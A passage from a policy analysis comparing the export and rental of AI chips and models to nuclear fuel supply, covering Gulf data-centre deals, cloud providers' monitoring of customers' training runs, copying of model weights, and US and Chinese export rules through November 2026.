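| Model access | Fuel supplied and returned | Answers | The supplier never hands over the weights, so it has nothing to take back |

Enriching uranium for a customer is routine business, and Russia did it for the Kazakh uranium in the IAEA's bank. The customer chooses the level of enrichment, but the enrichment company runs the centrifuges and can measure the product before it leaves, so it would not ship uranium enriched to 90% by mistake to a customer who ordered 4.5%.

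Renting out raw computing is much more permissive than its nuclear counterpart. The customer runs the process itself, and the provider may not see the trained model at all. Even if it does, no measurement describes a model as simply as the percentage of uranium-235 describes enriched uranium. An enrichment company would have to let customers operate its control room and leave with whatever they had made. The customer can also copy a trained model without limit, whereas a kilogram of LEU goes into one reactor once.

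Model access, by contrast, gives the user less than a fuel lease does. A country that leases fuel receives the fuel and produces plutonium by using it. Russia's problem at Bushehr has been getting the spent fuel back. A model's user holds nothing comparable, and in this respect is more like a country that buys electricity from a reactor across the border.

Unlike electricity, however, a model's answers might show the customer how to attack a network. Enough answers can also help to train a rival model, a technique called distillation. Egan (2025) notes in *Global Compute and National Security* that distillation takes a fraction of the computing used to train the original model. So even model access gives customers something they can keep, though much less than the weights would.

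A supplier-run data centre that only runs finished models resembles a nuclear power station that a foreign company owns and operates, while one that trains models resembles the black-box enrichment plant that Saudi Arabia may get. A reactor cannot enrich uranium, but the chips that answer a ministry's questions during the day could train a model at night. The operator's rules determine whether a data centre trains models, and an inspector walking through the building could not tell.

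The comparison also understates what customers lose by going without chips. A country without centrifuges can still get almost everything nuclear power offers by buying fuel, but a country with no chips and no right to rent them can use other people's models and cannot build one for its own language or laws. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that capable models have a much wider range of uses than enriched uranium, and O'Keefe makes the same point about chips. A supplier that withholds chips therefore has to offer more in exchange than one that withholds centrifuges.

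### The proposals to rent

People have argued for renting out computing through the cloud almost since the first chip controls. A year after those controls began, Foreign Policy's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023) called them too blunt, because they barred harmless commercial buyers in China along with dangerous ones, and too leaky, partly because people who could not buy chips could legally use them through the cloud. Renting can therefore replace a control only if somebody supervises the customers.

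Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that the United States offer more cloud access to chips in data centres on its own soil or in close allies' countries. Heim is also a lead author of the paper that compares chips to centrifuges. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) makes the fullest case for their proposal. It responds to the American decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved buyers in China.

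Part of that case is commercial, because renting brings in continuing income rather than a single payment. The rest concerns control. A cloud company can check who its customers are and turn some away, which a seller cannot do once a buyer has resold or smuggled the chips. It can also watch for prohibited activity, such as a training run large enough to produce a frontier model. And it can offer American models without releasing their weights, so customers cannot retrain them to remove the safeguards.

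These last two benefits come from different forms of supply. A cloud company has customers' training runs to watch only if it rents out raw computing, and then the customers keep the trained models. *Exporting Advanced Chips* recommends renting for countries that want to choose their own models, and those customers need raw computing, the more permissive form.

Egan's own report, for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is less opposed to exports. She would keep the most powerful computing in the United States and its closest allies and supply other partners with "subfrontier" amounts. She would continue partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop either from overtaking the United States. She also wants America to help partners get useful AI applications, partly so that fewer of them feel they need their own frontier data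 centres. Fuel suppliers have long hoped that reliable deliveries of LEU would similarly lead fewer countries to feel they need their own enrichment plants.

A limit on computing wears out, though. Egan cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, as methods improve. Suppose a partner has a tenth of what today's leading model required:

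halvings needed: log₂(10) ≈ 3.3

time: 3.3 × 8 months ≈ 27 months

After a little over two years, the partner could train today's leading model on the computing it already had. American laboratories would have moved ahead by then, so the limit would preserve their lead, but it would not keep any particular dangerous ability from the partner for long. A 5% ceiling on uranium enrichment does not weaken in this way, because the separative work needed to produce a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium does not fall as methods improve.

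O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* is the only one of these proposals that starts from nuclear diplomacy. It combines safety rules, shared benefits and controls on outsiders. The benefits could include subsidised models, computing reserved for inference, help adapting models to local needs, help building domestic capacity, or cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to take the lead in saying which benefits they would find attractive. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

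Computing reserved for inference is the item on O'Keefe's list most like reactor fuel, provided the supplier can stop customers from using it to train models. Building domestic capacity could be the opposite of supplying fuel, since it might leave the recipient with its own chips. O'Keefe also suggests extending export controls to large amounts of cloud computing, so he does not consider renting harmless in itself.

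His nuclear models are Eisenhower's speech, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA and the control of highly enriched uranium. He does not discuss fuel leases or fuel banks. *Exporting Advanced Chips* makes no nuclear comparison, and Egan bases the argument in her summary on competition with China. None of these proposals cites fuel supply as a precedent, so the failures of fuel supply don't refute them. The history does show that a contract needs to settle ownership early. Russia and Iran argued for two years over who owned the spent fuel. If a rental contract lets the customer own its trained weights, the provider gives up the equivalent claim at the start.

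The proposals also depend on limiting chip sales. A government that can buy chips freely has little reason to rent them under supervision, and *Exporting Advanced Chips* warns that large sales without conditions would undermine the alternatives. President Bush applied the same reasoning to nuclear fuel in 2004, when he paired guaranteed fuel with a refusal to sell enrichment equipment to new countries. Exporters have mostly refrained from selling enrichment technology, whereas American policy since 2025 has moved towards selling chips.

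### The case for selling

The Trump administration wants other countries to adopt American technology before they settle on Chinese technology. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting the whole "stack" of chips, models, applications and standards. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, summarized the aim as "Winning the AI race = market share."

David Sacks, another adviser to the president, warned that China was already exporting Huawei's chips together with DeepSeek's models. He argued that the United States would lose much of the world unless American products were as easy to get. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, cited 5G telephone networks as a precedent. He said countries bought Huawei's equipment because the United States had no comparable package to offer.

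Egan, who supports tighter enforcement against China, gives other reasons to export. Heavy restrictions alienate partners, and even close allies have begun to call for non-American computing. China is putting close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a state fund, so customers may eventually have another supplier. American companies also struggle to get enough electricity at home, and data centres in friendly countries with spare power let them run more computing.

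The government has since turned the policy into the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "super intelligence"). The programme had attracted 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as officials expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November the Commerce Department selected 33 consortia, whose exports get priority reviews (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). The department is also setting up a central office for such exports, which the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes as the main national gateway.

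Whether this wins lasting influence depends on how far buying one layer of the stack commits the customer to the next. A country with Huawei's 5G equipment has to use Huawei's software. Reactors tie their owners to a supplier in a similar way, which is why Iran still needs Russian fuel assemblies. AI chips don't, and a buyer of American chips may well use them to run a Chinese model such as Alibaba's Qwen. *Exporting Advanced Chips* reports that of 103 models from Chinese developers in 2024, 100 were developed using American hardware, and that in September 2025 Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open-source models.

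Dean Ball, the main author of the executive order behind the export policy, has the same worry. He wrote that the United States could end up subsidising foreign data centres that run Chinese models. He proposes that American model developers join with chip companies and data-centre operators to build the sites and run the services themselves. Suppliers would then run the exported data centres rather than sell them. "Exporting the full stack" can describe either arrangement, but suppliers keep far more control when they run the data centres.

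The threat from Huawei was also less immediate than Sacks suggested, at least in 2025. *Exporting Advanced Chips* put Huawei's production that year at 805,000 AI chips, well short of Chinese demand, and found that Huawei was not yet exporting any. Huawei itself did not plan to have a chip that matched the H200 until late 2027. On those figures, the United States had perhaps two years, one of which has passed, to attach conditions without losing customers to China.

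Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, also accept the programme's aim but doubt its method. They urge the administration to use it as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Official backing gains the United States nothing new if a country was going to buy American chips regardless, but it could be valuable if the customer had to accept an American operator to get it.

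### Who owns and runs the Gulf data centres

The Gulf states have become the main test of what American suppliers keep when the chips go abroad. Most of the agreements there combine local ownership with some American operation:

| Agreement | Local role | American role | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE (2024) | G42 owns the data centres | Microsoft runs its cloud inside them | Binding agreement between the companies; export licence with limits on use |
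| Stargate UAE (2025) | G42 owns and funds the site | OpenAI, Oracle and others supply and run the AI systems, as planned | Government partnership; G42 has needed no chip licence since July 2026 |
| Amazon and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia (2025) | HUMAIN invests jointly and builds models | Amazon runs the cloud | No published security agreement when announced |
| Nvidia and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia (2025) | HUMAIN operates the site | Nvidia supplies chips and software | No published security agreement when announced |
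| Qatar (2026) | Up to 100,000 chips for the state company QAI | Up to 200,000 chips for sites that American companies operate | Rules on physical and remote access; know-your-customer checks |

G42 is the UAE's leading AI company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. Its 2024 agreement with Microsoft has the most detailed safeguards yet made public. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion and took a board seat. G42, which had ties to Huawei and other Chinese companies, agreed to screen out Chinese customers.

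Chavez, in a study comparing the early Gulf deals for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains how the two companies enforce this. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. Microsoft also considered a "vault within a vault" to isolate the chips and model weights from the rest of the building.

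Arbitration works better for disputes over unpaid bills than for stolen models, because damages do not retrieve a copied file. The agreement also seems to cover only the computing that Microsoft runs, so G42 can do other AI work elsewhere in its data centres without being bound by it. A black-box plant has the same limitation, since its restrictions apply only to what happens inside it.

Stargate UAE is far larger. It is the first phase of a campus near Abu Dhabi that the U.S. and UAE presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the campus's planned capacity as 5 gigawatts, including 1 gigawatt in the first phase. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources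 say* (2026). The first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the campus, were due to start operating in 2026. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still listed them as expected that year.

Under a preliminary agreement in 2025, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Emirati company G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies would install the rest in data centres they ran there. Chavez expected the export licences to ban Chinese technology and staff from the sites, require logs of use and give the United States a right to inspect. Suppliers would therefore have run most of the computing, and the licences would have served as a check on G42's share.

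In July 2026 the United States removed much of that check. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the United States had loosened export controls on the UAE, citing the country's help against Iran, and that G42, its affiliate Core42 and American companies operating in the UAE no longer need licences for AI chips. The UAE became the first Arab country in A:5, the export rules' group of trusted partners, according to Ata (2026), in *Major US boost for UAE*.

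The change moves G42's share of the computing closer to an outright sale. The United States can still set conditions through its agreement with the Emirati government, and could withdraw the exemption. But withdrawal would affect only shipments that had not yet left, whereas a licence requirement lets officials examine every shipment beforehand. Nuclear policy was stricter. The United Arab Emirates had to renounce enrichment permanently in 2009 to get American reactor technology, but it may now import chips, the equivalent of centrifuges if the analogy holds, without a licence.

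Commercial interests may have played a part. The July rule also promised favourable treatment for chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule and its security risks.

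Putting the chips abroad can also expose them to attack, as the war with Iran showed. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces also issued a video naming Stargate UAE as a target. Reuters' sources said that the Emirates would probably replace the single campus with a network of sites, some of them underground, although the first phase would go ahead. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Renting computing located in the United States would have avoided this danger to the chips, but customers would have depended on the network connection.

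G42 also hopes to sell to others, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export. The Emirates would then go from being a customer for American computing to being a supplier, with customers the United States had never vetted. Saudi Arabia's wish to export nuclear fuel raises the same difficulty, but a remote user needs only an account, without the ship, port and export papers that a fuel shipment requires.

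The agreement with Qatar, announced on 23 November 2026, gives American operators a larger role. It covers up to 300,000 chips through 2028, two-thirds of which would go to data centres in Qatar run by American companies (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance continuously. A week before the deal, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported a rule tightening chip sales to some other foreign data centres, so American policy is loosening for favoured partners and tightening elsewhere.

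OpenAI offers governments its own version of these arrangements. *Exporting Advanced Chips* describes "OpenAI for Countries" as a plan to build data centres abroad and provide a ChatGPT suited to local needs. Stargate UAE is a large example. G42 owns the buildings, and the plan is for OpenAI and its American partners to run the models. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has said the first phase will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. Most of these users would have access only to the models, even though the chips are in their own country.

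The relationship has since spread beyond computing. OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Money gives a customer some influence over its supplier as long as the supplier still needs the money, but Iran's loan to Eurodif secured no uranium once the plant was running.

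In other countries, the OpenAI programme can involve much less. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile, supported by the American export programme, to help the government adopt AI, train civil servants and assist start-ups. The agreement is not binding and specifies no investment, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026). Chile gets no promise of a data centre. If OpenAI withdrew, Chile would keep the skills its civil servants had learned but would have no chips or model weights to use them on.

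## What the supplier can see and what the customer can carry away

A government that lets foreigners rent computing from its companies relies on the data centre operator to notice if a customer trains a forbidden model, and on some limit to what the customer can take home. Nuclear fuel supply has equivalents of both controls. IAEA inspectors monitor the fuel, and taking back the spent fuel is supposed to remove the plutonium.

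The idea that cloud companies should monitor their customers comes largely from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). It proposes that providers protect models and data from theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and cut off customers who break the rules. Banks already do similar work to combat money laundering.

### What a provider learns without reading the data

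Much of the information is in the provider's hands already, because it needs it to send bills, prevent fraud and keep the machines running. Heim and colleagues sorted it by how much it reveals:

| Information | What it shows | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet address | Who is renting, and perhaps from where | The customer can falsify much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | The most computing the customer can have used | Does not show the purpose |
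| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether machines are working on the same job | Customers can change the pattern, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy the processors and memory are | Whether the job looks like training | As above, and only some providers collect it |
| Code and data | What the model learns and from what | Providers do not normally look |

A provider can easily check the identity of a ministry, which has no reason to hide its name, but checks are harder when the customer resells computing, because the provider must also identify the reseller's customers. Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that shell companies can hide who owns a customer and that users can mask where they are. For the few customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers make the same enquiries as banks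 do into risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the real owner. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, judged know-your-customer checks incompatible with privacy rules, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026).

Billing records are more dependable because the provider itself allocates the chips. From them it can estimate how much computing a customer has used:

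operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 90 days, running at 34% of their peak speed. That is about 130 million chip-hours, which no provider could overlook. A 2023 executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

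The number of chips needed depends heavily on the assumed chip speed and utilisation. At the H100's advertised peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 38,000 chips would be enough, and at 50% utilisation 26,000 would. A provider that measures its chips' utilisation can use the real figure instead of an assumed one.

Even an exact total of chip-hours shows only the maximum size of any one training run. The same chip-hours could go into one very large model, twenty smaller ones or a service that answers questions from the public. A customer could also divide its work among several providers, each of which would see only a part. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds this hard to detect unless providers share information, and newer training methods have made it more practical. Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total, so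 that renting a very large cluster attracts attention even if the customer leaves before its total reaches the limit.

### Telling training from other work

O'Keefe's suggestion of computing reserved for inference works only if a provider can recognise training. It should be able to, because training involves working out how to adjust the weights, a step that inference skips and that takes about twice as much arithmetic as calculating the model's output. Large training runs in 2024 were also distinctive, with tens of thousands of chips staying evenly busy for weeks, exchanging data with one another in regular patterns but communicating little with the internet.

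When Heim and colleagues wrote, the best evidence came from a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases) that had sorted AI workloads with 95% accuracy. They pointed out that the researchers who built it had created most of the examples themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting a customer to the government. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari rated the technique ready for use with cooperative customers but found no systematic test against customers who disguised their work.

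Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, and in many of them they disguised training as something else. Once a second they recorded power, temperature, memory use and a few other readings, none of which exposes a customer's code or data. Their classifier recognised training with about 98% accuracy overall, but did considerably worse on some disguises it had not been trained on. The largest jobs used eight chips, so the result may not hold for a cluster of tens of thousands.

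The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training. If a provider ran 1,000 large jobs, ten of them training, then at the measured rates the classifier would catch nearly all ten and flag about 30 others, so three out of four flags would be wrong. The provider could ask all 40 customers for an explanation, but it could hardly cut them off on that evidence.

Later work on electricity use found more false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested five loads that drew power in the same rhythm as training but did not train a model. The detector classified all five as training, including a repeated calculation unrelated to AI. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares two versions of another detector. The more sensitive version caught all three hidden training runs but also flagged every sample of a normal stage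 of inference. The less sensitive version flagged only 2.4% of those samples but missed one of the hidden runs completely.

None of these readings shows what a model is for. A run on medical records and a run of the same size on viral genetic sequences could look much the same from outside. A provider could tell them apart by reading the customer's data, but few customers would accept that. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can run a program and certify the result without revealing the data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using it to check particular facts about a job. Heim and colleagues thought it could eventually show, for example, that a customer had run a required safety test, but as of 2024 nobody had fully proved the method in commercial use.

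### The inspector and the seller

The IAEA neither sells Bushehr's fuel nor buys its electricity. If Russia lost track of a fuel assembly, or chose to ignore its absence, IAEA inspectors with access to the plant could still find it missing. With rented computing, the company that monitors the customer is also paid by the customer.

A provider has a reason not to report a large customer, because it could lose the contract. Heim and colleagues worry most about providers with close financial ties to an AI developer, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, since both partners profit from rapid progress. They propose spot checks, licences for providers and a scheme for whistleblowers. Microsoft is in a similar position in the Gulf, where it has invested in G42 and is also supposed to enforce G42's compliance.

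American rules already require independence for a simpler task, confirming how fast chips are. Before certain chips can go to China, a laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the sale must test samples of them, according to the Federal Register (2026). The exporter must also give officials a list of remote users from China, Russia and six other places, but the company that receives the chips does the continuing checks on remote users itself.

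Providers also have to obey their own governments. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect information from cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used it to order Microsoft to open at least 42,000 accounts to it. China's intelligence law of 2017 obliges Chinese companies to help the state's intelligence work. According to Tan, cloud companies generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, though they have the technical means to do so. He lists the chance to learn about Chinese AI developers as one argument for letting them keep renting. He thinks these developers probably prefer data centres outside the United States because American agencies can see less there.

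An inspector who counts fuel assemblies learns little else about the country, but a cloud company may be monitoring machines that hold a customer's research, tax records and military plans. The customer can't easily tell whether the company is doing a safety check or spying.

The provider does have better access than the IAEA. Iran could keep inspectors away from Bushehr for months, but a remote customer cannot lock a provider out of its own building. Readings taken there are also more trustworthy. Rahman and Tajdari point out that someone who rents chips controls only the software, whereas someone who runs the hardware could falsify the readings. A provider can therefore monitor computing in Virginia more easily than computing in a data centre that G42 operates for itself.

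As a compromise, the provider could collect the readings and an outside body could check them. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information with the US government. That might reassure a private company, but it would be pointless if the customer were itself a government.

Ansari recommends the standard that IAEA seals meet, which allows tampering to be possible as long as it leaves evidence. A meter built into each chip could give an outside inspector a record that did not depend on the provider's honesty. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

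### A copy leaves the original in place

Bushehr's spent fuel is heavy and radioactive, which makes it expensive to return but also makes theft difficult to hide. If an assembly has been removed, inspectors who count the assemblies in the pool will find one missing.

Weights are far easier to move. A model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying it would take:

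2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

A portable drive could hold the whole model. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who finds the original in place cannot tell from that whether other copies exist.

Suppliers also have less time to react to a copied model than to stolen spent fuel. The fuel still needs reprocessing, whereas the model works as soon as its new owner loads it onto suitable chips. The customer may make several more copies before the supplier notices the first and complains.

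The supplier of computing has one advantage over the supplier of nuclear fuel, because the customer's model is trained on the supplier's machines, while plutonium forms in a reactor on the customer's soil. The supplier of computing can therefore try to stop the weights from leaving, which is more realistic than asking for them back. Providers already meter outgoing data, so a transfer of 2 terabytes would show up in their records. But encrypted weights look like any other large encrypted file, and the ordinary rental contract allows the customer to take them.

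### Substitutes for take-back

The most secure substitute is model access, because the customer never receives the weights. American export law has long treated this as different from handing over the technology. Until recently, the Bureau of Industry and Security held that a company was not exporting software if foreigners could use it on an American server but not download it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

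A supplier that provides model access cannot be sure that the answers are harmless or that nobody is using them to train a rival model. It could look for misuse in the questions and answers, but *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that monitoring every query intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. The supplier must also protect its weights from theft. Heim and colleagues thought good commercial security would stop most opportunistic attackers but would almost certainly fail against state-backed hackers. If the model runs in a data centre in the customer's country, the state trying to steal the weights may be the customer itself.

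Some customers will want a model of their own. They could train it on rented chips and agree to keep the weights on the supplier's servers. The supplier could then stop the model by closing the account, provided no copy of the weights had left those servers. To keep copies from leaving, the supplier would have to restrict large outgoing transfers and limit what software the customer could run, so the customer would no longer be renting raw compute in the full sense.

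Customers also fear that this arrangement lets the provider spy on them. A provider can offer confidential computing, which uses a trusted execution environment to keep the customer's work unreadable even to the provider. But this also makes it harder for the provider to tell whether an outgoing file contains model weights. Both sides would need to trust a program inside that environment to inspect outgoing files.

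A contract that requires deletion is the weakest substitute. The provider can erase the copies on its own machines, and the customer can sign a statement that it has erased the rest. No inspection can prove that statement, because a copy could be on any drive. A trusted execution environment could at best show what happened on one machine.

The promise still has some value when the customer is a company with assets and a reputation to lose, because breaking it would give the supplier grounds to end the contract and claim damages. It has very little value when the customer is a government preparing to break with its supplier. The British fuel guarantee of 2011, which includes a right to demand the material back, has a similar weakness, but in that case inspectors could at least see whether the uranium had been returned.

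### Models that anyone can download

All these precautions are less effective if the customer can get a good model elsewhere. Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A customer can run one of these open-weight models on its own chips or on chips rented from anybody, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Neither the developer nor any government can recall the copies. Adapting a published model also takes far fewer chips than training one from scratch, so the job may be too small for a provider to examine closely.

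*Beyond Training* cites one researcher's argument that capable open-weight models have made supervision by cloud companies partly obsolete, since people can run them in many places that the large providers do not control. The paper itself concludes that supervision through providers is necessary but insufficient. That seems right, because an open-weight model still needs chips, and serving a whole country takes a lot of them, so a supplier of computing keeps some influence even over a customer that runs somebody else's model.

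Only the governments of the countries where developers work could restrict the weights at their source. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a US export control on weights, but it applied only to certain advanced models whose developers kept the weights private. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework. It formally removed the control on weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule that removed it also tightened control over who may use American chips remotely, based on where the customer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters. The United States now controls the computing that produces a model more closely than the finished model.

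China is moving towards export controls on AI models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the export control list, which would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. These include top-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models), advanced AI agents and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

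AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover running a restricted Chinese model on servers abroad, but not using it through a website, an app or a programming interface. China would therefore distinguish between using a service and receiving the technology behind it, much as the older American policy on hosted software does.

As written, the draft would do little to stop open-weight models. It excludes technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for open-source releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). By 22 October the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration required to release models openly and license them abroad. The weights of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, became available for download at about the same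 time, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

The policy could become much stricter, since officials who grant licences automatically can later start refusing them. In July, Chinese authorities reportedly talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared, and public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

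If China held back its best new models, American suppliers could ask more of their customers, but the models already published would still be available. As long as these published models are good enough for a ministry's everyday work, a supplier can attach conditions only to what they don't provide, mainly the most capable models and enough computing to train new ones.

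## Chinese companies' use of rented chips and the US rule of November 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but for another four years it let Chinese companies rent the same chips abroad, and several of the largest did. This unplanned trial of remote access is the best available evidence of what customers do with rented computing when the supplier's government attaches no conditions to its use.

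### Who rented what

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's leading generation, in an Indonesian data centre. According to Tan, the company was training AI systems for finance and science. That December Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion, or $80,000 per chip, to use 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. Nvidia could not sell Blackwell chips to either company in China.

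Alibaba and ByteDance, which created TikTok, have trained their latest language models on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Tan thinks both companies relied mainly on such rentals for their most advanced models.

Megaspeed, based in Singapore, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Tan expects much of the region's new capacity to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years.

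At least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state have also sought access to restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

The chip controls therefore kept hardware out of China, but not what the hardware could produce. A developer that trains a model in Indonesia can copy the weights to Shanghai, and the model will still work if the data centre later closes the account. But these cases provide little evidence of how well supervised renting would work, because Egan and Heim want providers to check customers and watch for very large training runs, and American law didn't require a data centre in Indonesia to do either.

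### Why renting was lawful

American export controls apply to the movement of goods, software and technology. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to them, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The bureau left this advice in place when the chip controls began in 2022. An exporter might need a licence to ship a chip to Indonesia, but once the chip was there, its owner could generally rent it to a Chinese company.

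Exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, at any location outside the United States. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) describes the guidance in which the bureau confirmed this. Tencent could not put B200s in its own data centre in Japan unless the exporter had a licence, but it could pay a Japanese company to run them on its behalf.

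Nuclear suppliers restrict sales of centrifuges and also put conditions on the fuel. A customer of the IAEA's fuel bank, for example, has to accept safeguards on every kilogram. The United States had controlled AI chips, the equivalent of centrifuges, but had not regulated the computing they produce.

The bureau could have made each licence to export chips to a foreign data centre conditional on who would use them, without a new law. Tan says it had not historically used this power, probably because officials did not yet see remote access as an urgent threat. The AI Diffusion Rule, the BIS framework of January 2025 that also controlled model weights, would have partly restricted cloud access. It sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms for chips. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

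Past rentals may still cause legal trouble, because in the November rule the bureau makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster considers these assertions contestable.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026. It would let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate foreigners' use of any item covered by the export rules when they access it over the internet or through a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

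Before the act could restrict any rental, the bureau would have to write regulations. Cloud companies would then have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence. Companies operating in the United States or abroad could face civil or criminal penalties for breaking the rules.

The main legal change would concern chips on American soil. When a manufacturer sells chips to an American company for use in Virginia, nothing is exported, so the bureau has no export licence to attach conditions to. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, thought conditions on overseas data centres were "quite doable" but that conditions on domestic ones raised harder questions of law and jurisdiction. The act would give the bureau a clearer basis for regulating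 both.

Industry groups and some foreign governments oppose such a broad new power. The Senate had not passed the bill when Tan wrote in May 2026, and the bill will lapse if the Senate has not passed it when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The administration used its existing powers instead. Its interim final rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

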